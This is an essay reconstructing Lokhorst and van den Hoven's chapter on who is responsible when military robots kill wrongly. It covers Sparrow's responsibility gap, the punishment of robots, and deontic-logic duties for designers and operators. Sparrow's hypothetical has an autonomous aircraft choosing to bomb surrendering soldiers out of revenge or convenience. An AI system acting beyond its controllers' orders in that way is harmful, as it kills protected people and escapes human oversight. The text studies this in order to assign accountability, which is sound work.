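# Lokhorst and van den Hoven on assigning responsibility for military robots

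## The chapter and the problem it answers

Military robots are machines that take over some of a soldier's work. Most watch the enemy or clear mines, but a growing number carry weapons. If a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can try the soldier, and perhaps the officer who gave the order. It is harder to say who should stand trial if a robot shoots them. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that in some cases a court could not fairly try anyone, and so armies should not use such machines. Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven (2012) replied to that claim in a twelve-page book chapter, *Responsibility for military robots*.

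Lokhorst and van den Hoven argue, roughly, that people remain responsible for what military robots do, and that designers carry a large share of that responsibility because they decide in advance what a robot can do and what its users can control. This is a reconstruction from the table of contents, a review of the book, and the slides of a Dutch lecture, *Robotethiek en Robo-ethiek* (2013), because Delft University of Technology, where both men worked, lists the chapter in its repository without a copy. Lokhorst named the chapter as one of three bases for the lecture, in which he concluded that the ethics of the designers is decisive.

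Lokhorst is a logician who studied medicine before taking a doctorate in philosophy. His subjects include deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In KIVI's *Robot ethics and roboethics*, the Dutch engineers' society's announcement of his lecture, he promised to show that modern logic helps clarify who is responsible when an autonomous robot misbehaves, and is precise enough for programmers to implement. Van den Hoven's background is in the ethics of technology. ITU's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, a biography from the United Nations' telecommunication agency, describes him as a professor of moral philosophy and an expert in value-sensitive design, a method that turns moral values into design requirements from the start of a project.

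The chapter is the ninth in *Robot Ethics*, which Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012) edited for MIT Press, and the last of three in the book's military part. In the first of the three, Noel Sharkey discusses the push towards weapons that fire without human approval. In the second, Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello ask whether a robot could tell fighters from civilians when nobody wears a uniform and soldiers have to guess people's intentions from their behaviour. Both chapters raise the possibility that a machine will kill the wrong person, and the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought these worries led naturally to the question of responsibility. They credited Lokhorst and van den Hoven with a rigorous overview of the concept and with considering when responsibility could shift between a robot's designers and the robot itself. The first section of Lokhorst and van den Hoven's chapter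 has the same title as Sparrow's article, "Killer Robots".

### Kinds of robot and kinds of responsibility

The difficulty of finding someone to blame depends partly on how much a machine does without a person. A human operator steers and fires a remotely controlled weapon from a distance, often over a satellite link. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that requires a human to take some positive step before it selects or attacks a particular target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. When Sparrow wrote, the US Air Force was developing an autonomous weapon called the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. This small turbine-powered munition would search 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers, and choose which of three warhead configurations to use.

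Royakkers and Olsthoorn treat learning robots as a separate class. Unlike an autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules, a learning robot changes its own rules as it gains experience, and often nobody can predict what it will do later.

In his lecture, Lokhorst sorted robots into remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. He said that responsibility is clear for the first and last kinds but unclear for semi-autonomous robots, where people and machines share the work. He compared such cases to the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed 193 people, and the train crash at Eschede in Germany, which killed 101. So many people had contributed to these disasters that it was hard to say who was responsible, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands. Lokhorst gives no reason in his slides for calling the autonomous case clear, although Sparrow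 finds nobody to blame in that case.

The word "responsibility" also has two senses. Backward-looking responsibility, which is the sense that matters to Sparrow's argument, is being open to blame or punishment for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is having a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. An officer who takes charge of prisoners has a forward-looking responsibility for their safety. If they die because she neglected them, she is also responsible in the backward-looking sense, unless she has an excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance she could not help. If she does everything her duty requires and a prisoner dies anyway, she deserves no blame.

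### The responsibility gap before Sparrow

The general problem is older than the debate about weapons. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias illustrated it with a Mars rover, an office lift, a program that diagnoses lung cancer and a robotic toy dog. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual tells the user what the machine will do. This passes control from the maker to the user, who accepts responsibility for the result by switching the machine on. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the maker.

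Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that picks its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and contained no mistake, and that the rover relied on experience it gathered long after he had finished his work. Matthias used "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

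He did not think society could realistically give up such machines, and he concluded that it faced a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Sparrow, who does not cite him, diagnosed a similar problem with weapons but drew the opposite practical conclusion.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow built his argument around one imaginary case, in which an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulated that there was no targeting error or confusion in the aircraft's orders, and that it fully understood the likely consequences. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted to frighten other soldiers who were watching, or to avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. Sparrow adds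 in a note that the aircraft might only be weighing battlefield factors in a way that an observer would interpret as having reasons. None of these reasons justifies the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

These stipulations matter, because they remove the easy answers. If the aircraft had malfunctioned, investigators could look for a careless manufacturer, and if its orders had been criminal they could charge the officer who gave them. Sparrow wanted a case in which everyone had done their job and the soldiers were still dead. Set out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

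1. A side fights a just war only if someone can bear moral and legal responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The designers and programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the weapon chose to do.
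4. The officer is not responsible, because the orders did not determine what the weapon chose to do.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

The first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just-war theory that governs how armies fight. Sparrow defended it mainly as a matter of respect. He argued that killing enemies without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argued that the other rules of war depend on it. For example, the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets assumes that someone can be identified as responsible for an attack that breaks it. If nobody could be held responsible, there could also be no prosecutions, which would have disastrous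 effects on how armies behave. He accepted that nobody is at fault for some accidents, but he objected to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold individuals responsible. He suggested that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

Sparrow's argument also depends heavily on a strong sense of "autonomous". He meant machines that act for reasons arising from their own internal states, something like beliefs and desires, and that revise those states as they learn. A machine with fixed rules can select and attack targets without further human input, but it isn't autonomous in this sense. He thought a missile that finds its own way to a target raised no new moral question. He also tied autonomy to responsibility by definition, so that if an agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, nobody else is responsible for them. He softened this in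 a note, conceding that other people can share responsibility for an agent's circumstances or for having helped it. He left open whether machines would ever have this kind of autonomy and asked what would follow if they did.

Sparrow considered the designers first. It is fair to blame them if they were negligent, but he thought they might not have been. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. His more important reason for not blaming them is that an autonomous system can, by its nature, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The more it learns from its surroundings, the less its behavior reflects the original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

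That seems to leave the commanding officer, whom the armed forces preferred to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow agreed that the comparison with artillery works if a weapon's autonomy only means that it is unpredictable. But if the weapon, unlike a shell, really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

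Sparrow argued against blaming the machine. Being responsible for a crime, he said, means being a fit object of punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. None of this would be punishment unless the robot's suffering moved people as human suffering does, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubted that any machine would meet this condition. One that did would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. The army would then lose its main reason for building robots, which was to spare its soldiers.

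Machines could therefore become too independent for anyone else to be responsible for them long before they could be responsible themselves. Sparrow compared them to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but do not understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment. He also considered simply holding the officer responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the victims someone to hold responsible, but he found it unfair to the officer, who would be blamed for something beyond his control.

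Sparrow accepted that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he did not expect the rule to last. Combat was becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy could jam the radio link on which approval depends. Once one country had weapons that worked without approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow. He added that even while the rule lasts, human approval may not settle who is responsible. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. This doubt also applies to Lokhorst's position, because he ended his lecture by insisting that trained military personnel stay in the loop.

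Others shared Sparrow's worries. In 2009 he, Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns to restrict armed robots. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report that a large majority at its expert workshop in Berlin in 2010 signed a statement that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. Sharkey wrote that year that there is no way to punish a robot, which leaves responsibility somewhere along a chain from the manufacturer to the operator.

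Judging by the order of their sections, Lokhorst and van den Hoven seem to reply in three steps. In "Responsibility, Punishment, and Blame" they take up Sparrow's question of who can be blamed when a robot, such as the one in the surrender case, kills wrongly. "The Logic of Responsibility" appears to move from blame to duty, using logic to state exactly what each person must bring about or prevent. The last step, "Design of Military Robots", concerns how engineers can build the machine so that people can carry out those duties.

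## Deciding whether the designer, the commander or the robot can be blamed

Lokhorst and van den Hoven seem to have blamed a robot's wrongs mainly on the people who build it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, cites their chapter for the view that developers may be responsible. Other views he lists place responsibility on commanders, politicians, the weapon itself, or several parties together. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite the chapter less specifically, among discussions of whether to blame a machine's funder, inventor, programmer or operator, or the machine itself.

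The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews described the chapter as more open to holding the robot responsible. They thought it considered when responsibility could shift between designers and robot. Both descriptions can be right if Lokhorst and van den Hoven considered the robot as a candidate and rejected it. Lokhorst certainly rejected it in his lecture the following year, using three categories from the philosopher Jim Moor. An implicit ethical agent behaves in line with moral rules, an explicit one follows moral rules that someone has built into it, and a full one can make ethical decisions and justify them. Lokhorst saw no difficulty in assigning responsibility for implicit agents. He called explicit ones a mirage because no existing moral theory gives a programmer workable instructions. For example, a robot that had to weigh the consequences of its actions would then have to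 weigh the consequences of those consequences, and so on without end. He thought it bizarre to treat a robot as a full agent and describe it as courts describe people, with wishes and intentions, a fear of punishment and a hope of reward. If the chapter took the same view, people remain responsible however capable the robot becomes, and the remaining dispute is over which people.

### The designers

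Sparrow excused designers because an autonomous weapon makes choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. But ignorance excuses people only if they could not have avoided it, and a designer who builds a weapon to learn and choose for itself knows from the start that it will do things nobody planned. She can expect it to bomb the wrong column of soldiers sometimes, even if she cannot say which one, and she can test it for longer, limit what it can attack, or refuse to build it.

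His comparison with parents has a similar weakness. Parents do not choose a child's character from a specification or test the child in a simulator. The child also grows into an adult whom other people can blame instead of the parents. The makers of a robot that nobody can punish cannot pass on the blame in this way.

Sparrow was more convincing when he said that designers can warn the army about a weapon's faults. A warning gives the army a share of the responsibility, but it does not excuse designers who should have removed the fault or who described it too vaguely for anyone to act on. Lokhorst gave the Geneva Conventions as an example of vagueness in the law itself. They require soldiers to spare non-combatants as far as possible, and soldiers have to use common sense to decide who is one. He doubted that a robot could do this, and wanted people to make the conventions as clear as the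 rules of chess before building them into a machine. A designer who goes ahead without such rules knows that the weapon will meet cases its instructions do not cover.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn gave designers a smaller role. They began with commanders, who are normally responsible, and argued that commanders typically remain responsible even when a robot acts autonomously. They then considered designers, manufacturers and operators. The two positions are compatible, since a court can convict both an officer who used a weapon recklessly and an engineer who built it carelessly. Neither does much to settle Sparrow's surrender case, in which everybody had done their job. A designer who had tested the aircraft properly and clearly warned of its remaining faults would have to answer many questions, but it is hard to see what she would be guilty of. So Sparrow's premise that designers are not responsible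 fails as a general rule, although it may hold for careful designers.

### The commander

Himmelreich disputed the premise that the officer is not responsible. He took it to rest on the claims that people are responsible only for what they control and that an officer does not control a weapon that picks its own targets. He granted the first claim for the sake of argument and denied the second. In his main example, an officer orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

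According to his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order that meets two conditions:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If she did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

Suppose the officer orders the drone to bomb one compound at a set time. A reliable drone bombs the compound whenever she gives the order and never otherwise, so she controls the bombing even though the drone carries it out. On the patrol, however, there are situations very like the actual one in which the drone receives the same order and attacks another target, or none. The first condition therefore fails, and the officer does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers.

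Himmelreich distinguished a particular outcome, in which the drone flies and bombs these soldiers, from a broader probabilistic outcome, which includes the first and in which the drone flies and bombs either some target or none. The officer controls the probabilistic outcome because it occurs in every similar situation in which she sends out the drone, and in none in which she keeps it on the ground. She therefore controls whether anyone is put at risk of a wrongful bombing. Himmelreich argued that this satisfies the control requirement for holding her responsible.

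Himmelreich supported this with two imaginary cases. In the first, a killer has two victims at his mercy and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse him because he did not control which of them died. The killer means harm and a commander may not, so the second case involves good intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich thought she must answer for her decision by explaining it and perhaps apologising. Whether she also deserves blame depends on such things as the evidence she had and the duties of her post, and she does deserve it if she was negligent or reckless.

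This establishes less than it seems to. The probabilistic outcome covers every possible result of the patrol, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the drone takes off. An officer who sends out a human pilot has the same control. If the pilot murders prisoners against orders, people blame him for the murder and the officer, at most, for having sent him. Himmelreich himself denied that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. He defined a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for something a machine did, although a person who did the same thing would be. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers still seems to fit that definition. Himmelreich replied that the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" might be true because of what the killer controls more widely, but he left open what such sentences mean.

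Himmelreich noted that three claims about the officer cannot all be true: she does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the bombing. He rejected the third. Some philosophers reject the first by using a weaker idea of control. Others reject the second and trace her responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, the officer could be responsible for the deaths because she chose to launch the drone. But the comparison supports blaming her only if the launch was wrong, as drinking before driving is. If she launched a well-tested weapon for good reasons, Sparrow could still object that blaming her is unfair.

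The commander might also plead that she could not have known what the robot would do. Himmelreich answered that everyone knows weapons and soldiers sometimes hit the wrong people, and that armies test new weapons and tell commanders how likely they are to malfunction. He thought this applied equally to a drone that mistakes its targets for legitimate ones and to a drone that, like Sparrow's aircraft, means to kill people it should spare. The second case is harder to accept, because an officer can learn from tests how often a drone confuses a farmer with a fighter, but may learn very little about whether it will one day take revenge. Himmelreich did not say how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the risk a commander controls.

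*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) rejects this plea, though modern AI systems make it more tempting because people often cannot tell why a system reached a particular decision. People under stress also make decisions that are hard to reconstruct, because of fear, faulty memory and lack of time. An AI system can at least record the information it considered and the options it rejected, and a court could use that record against a commander. According to the paper, the ethical problem is machines that do not behave predictably enough.

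An officer can know how often a weapon fails without understanding why, so opacity alone is a poor excuse. Unpredictability is a more serious problem, particularly if a weapon keeps learning after testing, because the test results may no longer describe it. Seumas Miller argued in 2025 that self-learning weapons are not necessarily unacceptable, even though they are unpredictable, as long as armies use them under restricted conditions. An officer who deployed one with no idea how it would behave would be reckless, which would be a reason to blame her.

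### The robot

Sparrow ruled out blaming the robot because he held that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Lokhorst devoted much of his lecture to courts that did not require the offender to suffer. In ancient Athens, the court at the Prytaneion, a public building, tried objects that had killed people. According to the orator Demosthenes, it heard cases against a stone or a piece of wood or iron when people had the object but did not know who had thrown it. The presiding officials had to remove the object beyond the border. Plato proposed a similar law, with an exception for lightning.

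In one story Lokhorst told, an enemy of the dead Olympic victor Theagenes flogged his statue on the island of Thasos every night, until it fell on the man and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians sank it in the sea. In another case, closer to the argument about robots, a boy accidentally killed someone with a spear, and it was unclear whether to try the boy, the spear, both or neither.

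Lokhorst suggested that people put objects on trial to prevent a repetition, restore the moral order, express their anger or achieve closure. None of these purposes requires the object to suffer. He thought the practice survived in American lawsuits against ships, and asked whether drones were a reason to bring back the Prytaneion, the Athenian court that held such trials. The comparison may not come from the chapter, because he listed another paper with van den Hoven, "Statues and robots on trial", as forthcoming.

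*Punishing Robots* applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons and separates four purposes of punishment. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it. Retribution, which means making offenders suffer for what they did, is impossible with a machine that feels nothing. Deterrence is the difficult case, because people fear punishment for its unpleasantness. The paper argues that a threat only has to endanger something the agent is trying to achieve.

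Suppose a commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed opponents without killing more than three unarmed people. Each unarmed person it kills brings it closer to the limit and makes failure more likely, so the robot has a reason to avoid such deaths. Alternatively, the commander could tell the robot that if it kills anyone unarmed, there is a 90% probability that its mission will count as a failure. It would then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10%. Lokhorst and van den Hoven admit that the first order has a flaw. If the robot had cleared three of four rooms without killing any civilians, and only three were in the last room, it could throw grenades into that room without exceeding the limit.

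A larger difficulty is that both methods need a robot that reliably pursues the goals its commander sets, whereas Sparrow's aircraft killed for reasons of its own. If commanders can set a robot's goals precisely enough to deter it from killing civilians, they probably control it well enough to be held responsible for what it does. But *Punishing Robots* accepts Sparrow's claim that they lack this control.

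Lokhorst and van den Hoven conclude that retribution matters less than the soldiers' lives that robots might save. They point out that countries often give up retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito. They try to show that robots can be punished, but they concede that nobody can make a robot suffer, which is what Sparrow meant by punishment. Their real disagreement is therefore with his first premise, that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths. Reprogramming a robot does little to show the dead and their relatives the respect Sparrow thought they were owed.

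The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more ambitious and defends punishing robots, an idea that most theorists find "utterly ludicrous", according to George Lucas, formerly of the US Naval Academy. The essay treats robots that people can punish as a goal for engineers, with an error signal as a kind of machine guilt, but does not try to solve the design problem. If someone solved it and the robot's guilt involved real suffering, the army would face Sparrow's objection that destroying the robot would matter as much as a soldier's death.

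Responsibility might also pass to robots gradually. Thomas Hellström based his account on "autonomous power", which he defined, as quoted by Himmelreich, by the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can perform on its own. A land mine has very little autonomous power, and a robot would normally gain more by learning. Himmelreich objected that autonomous power, unlike control, plays no role in existing discussions of moral or legal responsibility. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also suggests that a machine could do a great deal on its own without understanding what it does.

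Ordinary people may judge robots anyway. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 Americans a story about "Jarvis", who uses a fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a farm employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence. The researchers also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. People's ratings of how wrong the action was did not differ significantly between the employee, the company and the robot, but Jarvis's knowledge had a large effect. The result suggests that victims might welcome a robot's trial, much as the sons on Thasos wanted a case against the statue. It does not make robots proper objects of blame, because people can be mistaken about machines, as Stuart and Kneer accept.

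### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom *Punishing Robots* cites on malfunctioning weapons, argued that some wrongful killings by autonomous weapons could be nobody's fault. Engineers know that anything they build will sometimes fail, and they decide how much failure to tolerate. A town might build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods because a stronger one would cost too much. If that decision was reasonable and such a flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Simpson and Müller argued that autonomous weapons could still be permissible if they distributed the risks of war fairly, for instance by putting civilians in no more danger than human soldiers would.

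This also denies Sparrow's first premise, although he had already allowed for blameless accidents. His demand for someone to hold responsible is strong when a machine chooses to kill prisoners. No army should set an acceptable rate of war crimes, and it should prosecute every soldier who commits one. The demand is weaker when a drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter, because soldiers make that mistake too and don't always deserve punishment for it. Even then, somebody has to decide how many mistakes are tolerable, check that the weapon stays within that limit and withdraw it if it doesn't. Anyone who does one of these jobs badly can be at fault for the resulting deaths.

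## Stating each person's duties in deontic logic

Whether a designer, a commander or an operator did wrong depends on what each had a duty to do. Lokhorst and van den Hoven seem to have used logic to answer this question in their section "The Logic of Responsibility". The formulas below are a reconstruction based on a logic the two published ten years earlier, van den Hoven's writing about people who depend on computers, and the standard logic of action, so they may differ from the chapter's own.

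### Obligation, action and ability

Deontic logic began as a branch of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Deontic logic adds symbols, which logicians call operators, to ordinary sentences. This report uses "operator" only for the person who supervises a robot.

The basic symbol is O, for "it ought to be that". On the standard account, "O(no unlawful attack occurs)" is true if no unlawful attack occurs in any ideal course of events, where nobody breaks a rule. But the formula does not refer to any person, so it would still be true if only bad weather could keep the robot on the ground.

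To bring in a person, logicians write [a stit: p], short for "a sees to it that p". The formula is true when a's choice guarantees p, whatever everyone else does, and p was not going to happen anyway. An operator who switches a robot off sees to it that the robot attacks nobody. An operator who hopes for rain does not, even if it rains. Van Den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, joined this symbol to symbols for obligation and knowledge, according to Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, a Delft thesis that van den Hoven supervised. All three later used the combination in Wiegel, Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2005), *Privacy, Deontic Epistemic Action Logic and Software Agents*. With it, the operator's duty becomes:

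O[operator stit: no unlawful attack occurs]

The diamond, ◇, means "it is possible that". Placed in front of a stit formula, it says that the person can do the thing, because at least one of the choices open at that moment would guarantee it. This gives an exact form to the old principle that "ought" implies "can":

If O[operator stit: p], then ◇[operator stit: p]

Read backwards, the principle says that an operator who cannot prevent an unlawful attack has no duty to prevent it. Somebody else may have decided what the operator can do, and usually that person is the designer. Her duty needs one more symbol, "later":

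O[designer stit: later ◇[operator stit: no unlawful attack occurs]]

In words, the designer ought to see to it that the operator will later be able to see to it that no unlawful attack occurs. The word "later" is necessary because the choices open to the operator at a given moment don't depend on what the designer does at that same moment, so she cannot see to it that he has them. She can only affect the choices he will have in future. Without "later", the formula would demand something impossible of her, and by the same principle she would have no such duty.

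"Later" has to mean "whenever the robot is about to attack". If it meant "at some later time", a designer could meet her duty with controls that worked for one day of training and never again. The formula requires only that the operator be able to prevent the attack, because stit logic treats people as choosing independently. The designer can therefore give the operator the option of preventing the attack, but she can't ensure that he takes it.

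### Keeping a duty possible

Van den Hoven had described a similar duty in his work on office computers, control towers and other settings where people rely on machines for information. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he worried that these people might become unable to judge for themselves what is right, or to account to others for their actions. Rooksby (2009) sets out the argument in detail in *How to be a responsible slave*. A worker is "epistemically enslaved", in van den Hoven's phrase, if he depends on a system whose output he cannot check, under conditions that rule out the usual ways of testing an expert. One of these conditions is the pressure of having to decide in very little time and without outside help. Van den Hoven concluded that such a worker is not morally responsible for a disaster he helps to cause.

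That conclusion could excuse almost anyone who works with a computer, so van den Hoven added duties that apply earlier. A task responsibility is a duty to see to it that something happens, and a negative task responsibility is a duty to see to it that no harm comes of doing it. A meta-task responsibility is a duty to see to it that it is possible to fulfil both. Without this third duty, people could use "ought implies can" to escape a duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. Suppose an operator turns off an alarm so that he can sleep. When the robot attacks, he cannot stop it, so at that moment he has no duty to stop it. But by turning off the alarm, he broke his duty to stay able to stop it.

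In this definition, the same person has the task and the duty to keep it possible. The designer's formula involves two people and does not follow from the definition. Van den Hoven applied the idea to IT professionals as well as users, but he described it as a duty to see to it that one can fulfil one's own lower-order responsibilities. Deriving the designer's duty from this requires a further premise, that part of her own job is to make a weapon soldiers can use lawfully. Most people would accept this claim about her job, but logic alone does not establish it.

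Rooksby thought that even the original version could require the impossible of ordinary employees. They cannot find programming errors in an expert system, and its designers cannot guarantee that it has none. A junior employee might also have to find out whether a superior had fed the system false information. An operator in the same position would have to investigate the intelligence reports behind every target. The objection is weaker for a designer, who can test and change the system, although she cannot test everything.

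### Three seconds to check a target

A variant of Sparrow's surrender case shows how the duties work. Suppose the aircraft shows its intended target to a human operator and then attacks unless he objects. To object, he must mark the people on the screen who have surrendered. All the numbers here are invented: checking and marking a target takes 10 seconds, and the interface allows 3. The aircraft shows him the column of surrendering soldiers and bombs it 3 seconds later. The reasoning then goes:

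1. The designer ought to see to it that the operator can prevent an unlawful attack whenever the aircraft is about to make one. The commander has the same duty when choosing the settings and launching the aircraft.
2. The operator can prevent this attack only by completing a 10-second check in 3 seconds, so he cannot prevent it.
3. Because "ought" implies "can", he has no duty to prevent it at that moment.
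4. The designer could have allowed 12 seconds, and the commander could have kept the aircraft on the ground.
5. So the designer and the commander each breached a duty, and the operator did not.

Small changes to the facts give different answers:

| What happened | Could the operator prevent the attack? | Who breached a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer allowed 3 seconds and the commander launched the aircraft | No | The designer and the commander |
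| The designer allowed 12 seconds and the operator did not look at the screen | Yes | The operator |
| The designer allowed 12 seconds and the commander cut this to 3 | No | The commander, and also the designer if she could have locked the setting |

The example is easier than most real cases because the operator cannot object without checking. If the designer added a button that stops an attack at once, the operator could prevent every unlawful attack by stopping every attack, and he could no longer use the short window as an excuse. But he would also stop the lawful attacks that his commander wants, because he cannot tell them from the unlawful ones in 3 seconds.

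Formulas with only "can" and "sees to it" don't capture this difficulty. If the operator presses the button on a guess and the soldiers have surrendered, his choice guarantees that no unlawful attack occurs, so under the logic he was able to prevent it. The designer's duty would be better stated using the 2002 logic's symbol for knowledge, to require that the operator can know before an attack whether it is lawful. His commander would still have to tell him what to do when he doesn't know. An order to stop every unchecked attack would protect prisoners, but with a 3-second window it would also make the aircraft nearly useless, which would give the army a good reason to demand a longer window.

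Rooksby made a related point about French police officers who shot dead the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Even if they had to accept the listing, it did not instruct them to shoot, and she assumed they had less deadly options, so they could still be answerable for how they responded. She also doubted that people in such jobs have to believe their computers. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the system lists as clear, and act on the system's information only because it is usually more reliable than she is. An operator with a stop button who sees raised hands on the screen is in a similar position, and 3 seconds may be long enough for that.

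Sparrow's original case had no operator who could have been given more time. Nobody could stop the aircraft once it had chosen its target, so the designer could meet her duty only by not building it, and the commander only by not launching it. Sparrow stipulated that everyone had done their job, but someone who accepts the duties in the example should reply that they had not, because they had released a weapon that nobody could stop. This reply identifies people who did wrong, but it also means agreeing with Sparrow that armies should not use such weapons. Lokhorst accepted this in his lecture, where one of his conclusions was that there should be no autonomous robots.

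### The problem of many hands

The example involves only three people, but many more work on a real weapon. Lokhorst remarked that "many hands" names a problem, not its solution. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. The company's managers had earlier rejected requests from its captains for a warning light. The managers' role is easy to miss if one asks only who should have closed the doors, but it is clear if one asks who could have made it possible for the captain to know that they were open.

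Some duties are harder to divide. Suppose that stopping a robot takes a command from the operator while a technician keeps the radio link open. Together they can guarantee that the robot stops, but neither can alone. "Ought implies can" therefore allows a duty for the pair,

O[operator and technician stit: the robot stops]

but no such duty for either of them separately. If the robot kills someone, each can truthfully say that he could not have guaranteed that it would stop. Each could still have had a duty to do his own part, provided that someone had told him what his part was.

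This may be why Lokhorst considered semi-autonomous robots the unclear case. Before such a robot attacks, it must supply a target and a person must approve it, and that person may have little time and no other information. An autonomous weapon has no operator at the moment of attack, so there are fewer people to consider. But it can also have many designers and commanders, and calling the case clear also requires assuming that they had duties to control it.

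Rooksby argued that duties of this kind fall first on a group. A man who is the only person feeding his dog must make sure he is free on Saturday to go to the butcher. An employee does not have to make sure that every colleague is doing his job, because the organisation can appoint supervisors or commission an independent review. If one member cannot do his part, the others must see that someone does it, but no particular member has to do it until the group decides who will. Rooksby admitted that this might leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster, which she called a different sort of problem but Sparrow sees as the whole problem. An army can reduce this problem by naming a person who must assign the parts. If nobody assigns them, that person has breached a duty.

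Miller answers that several people can be responsible together. If politicians or commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible when it causes unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In the timed example, this could include the operator. He could not stop the attack, but if he had trained on the interface, he knew that 3 seconds was too short and could have reported it. Miller's answer works for people who knew about the danger and had some choice. If a hundred engineers each made a reasonable decision, and the danger came from a combination of those decisions that none of them could have foreseen, they have no individual responsibility to share.

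### From a breach to blame

A derivation can show that someone breached a duty without showing that she deserves blame. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Bharosa and van den Hoven, 2022) lists moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge as conditions for holding a person responsible. A designer who chose a 3-second window because the army had sent her faulty test results lacked knowledge. If she could not have noticed the fault, she has an excuse for breaching her duty. A commander may also have an excuse if nobody told him about the window, although commanders usually ought to ask.

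Part of the trouble is that "sees to it that" requires a guarantee, so a designer who tests an interface carefully has still failed if it freezes once in battle. Rooksby suggested requiring only "reasonable steps" to keep a task possible. This is fairer, but the formula is no longer enough to decide the case, because someone has to judge which steps were reasonable.

Harbers, Baar and Peeters (2014), in *Designing for responsibility*, hold that the army is legally responsible for the robots it deploys, even if it cannot take moral responsibility for them. Under such a rule, relatives of the people killed would know whom to sue. But Sparrow also wanted someone who could fairly answer for the decision to kill, and an army that does not understand its own weapons cannot provide such a person.

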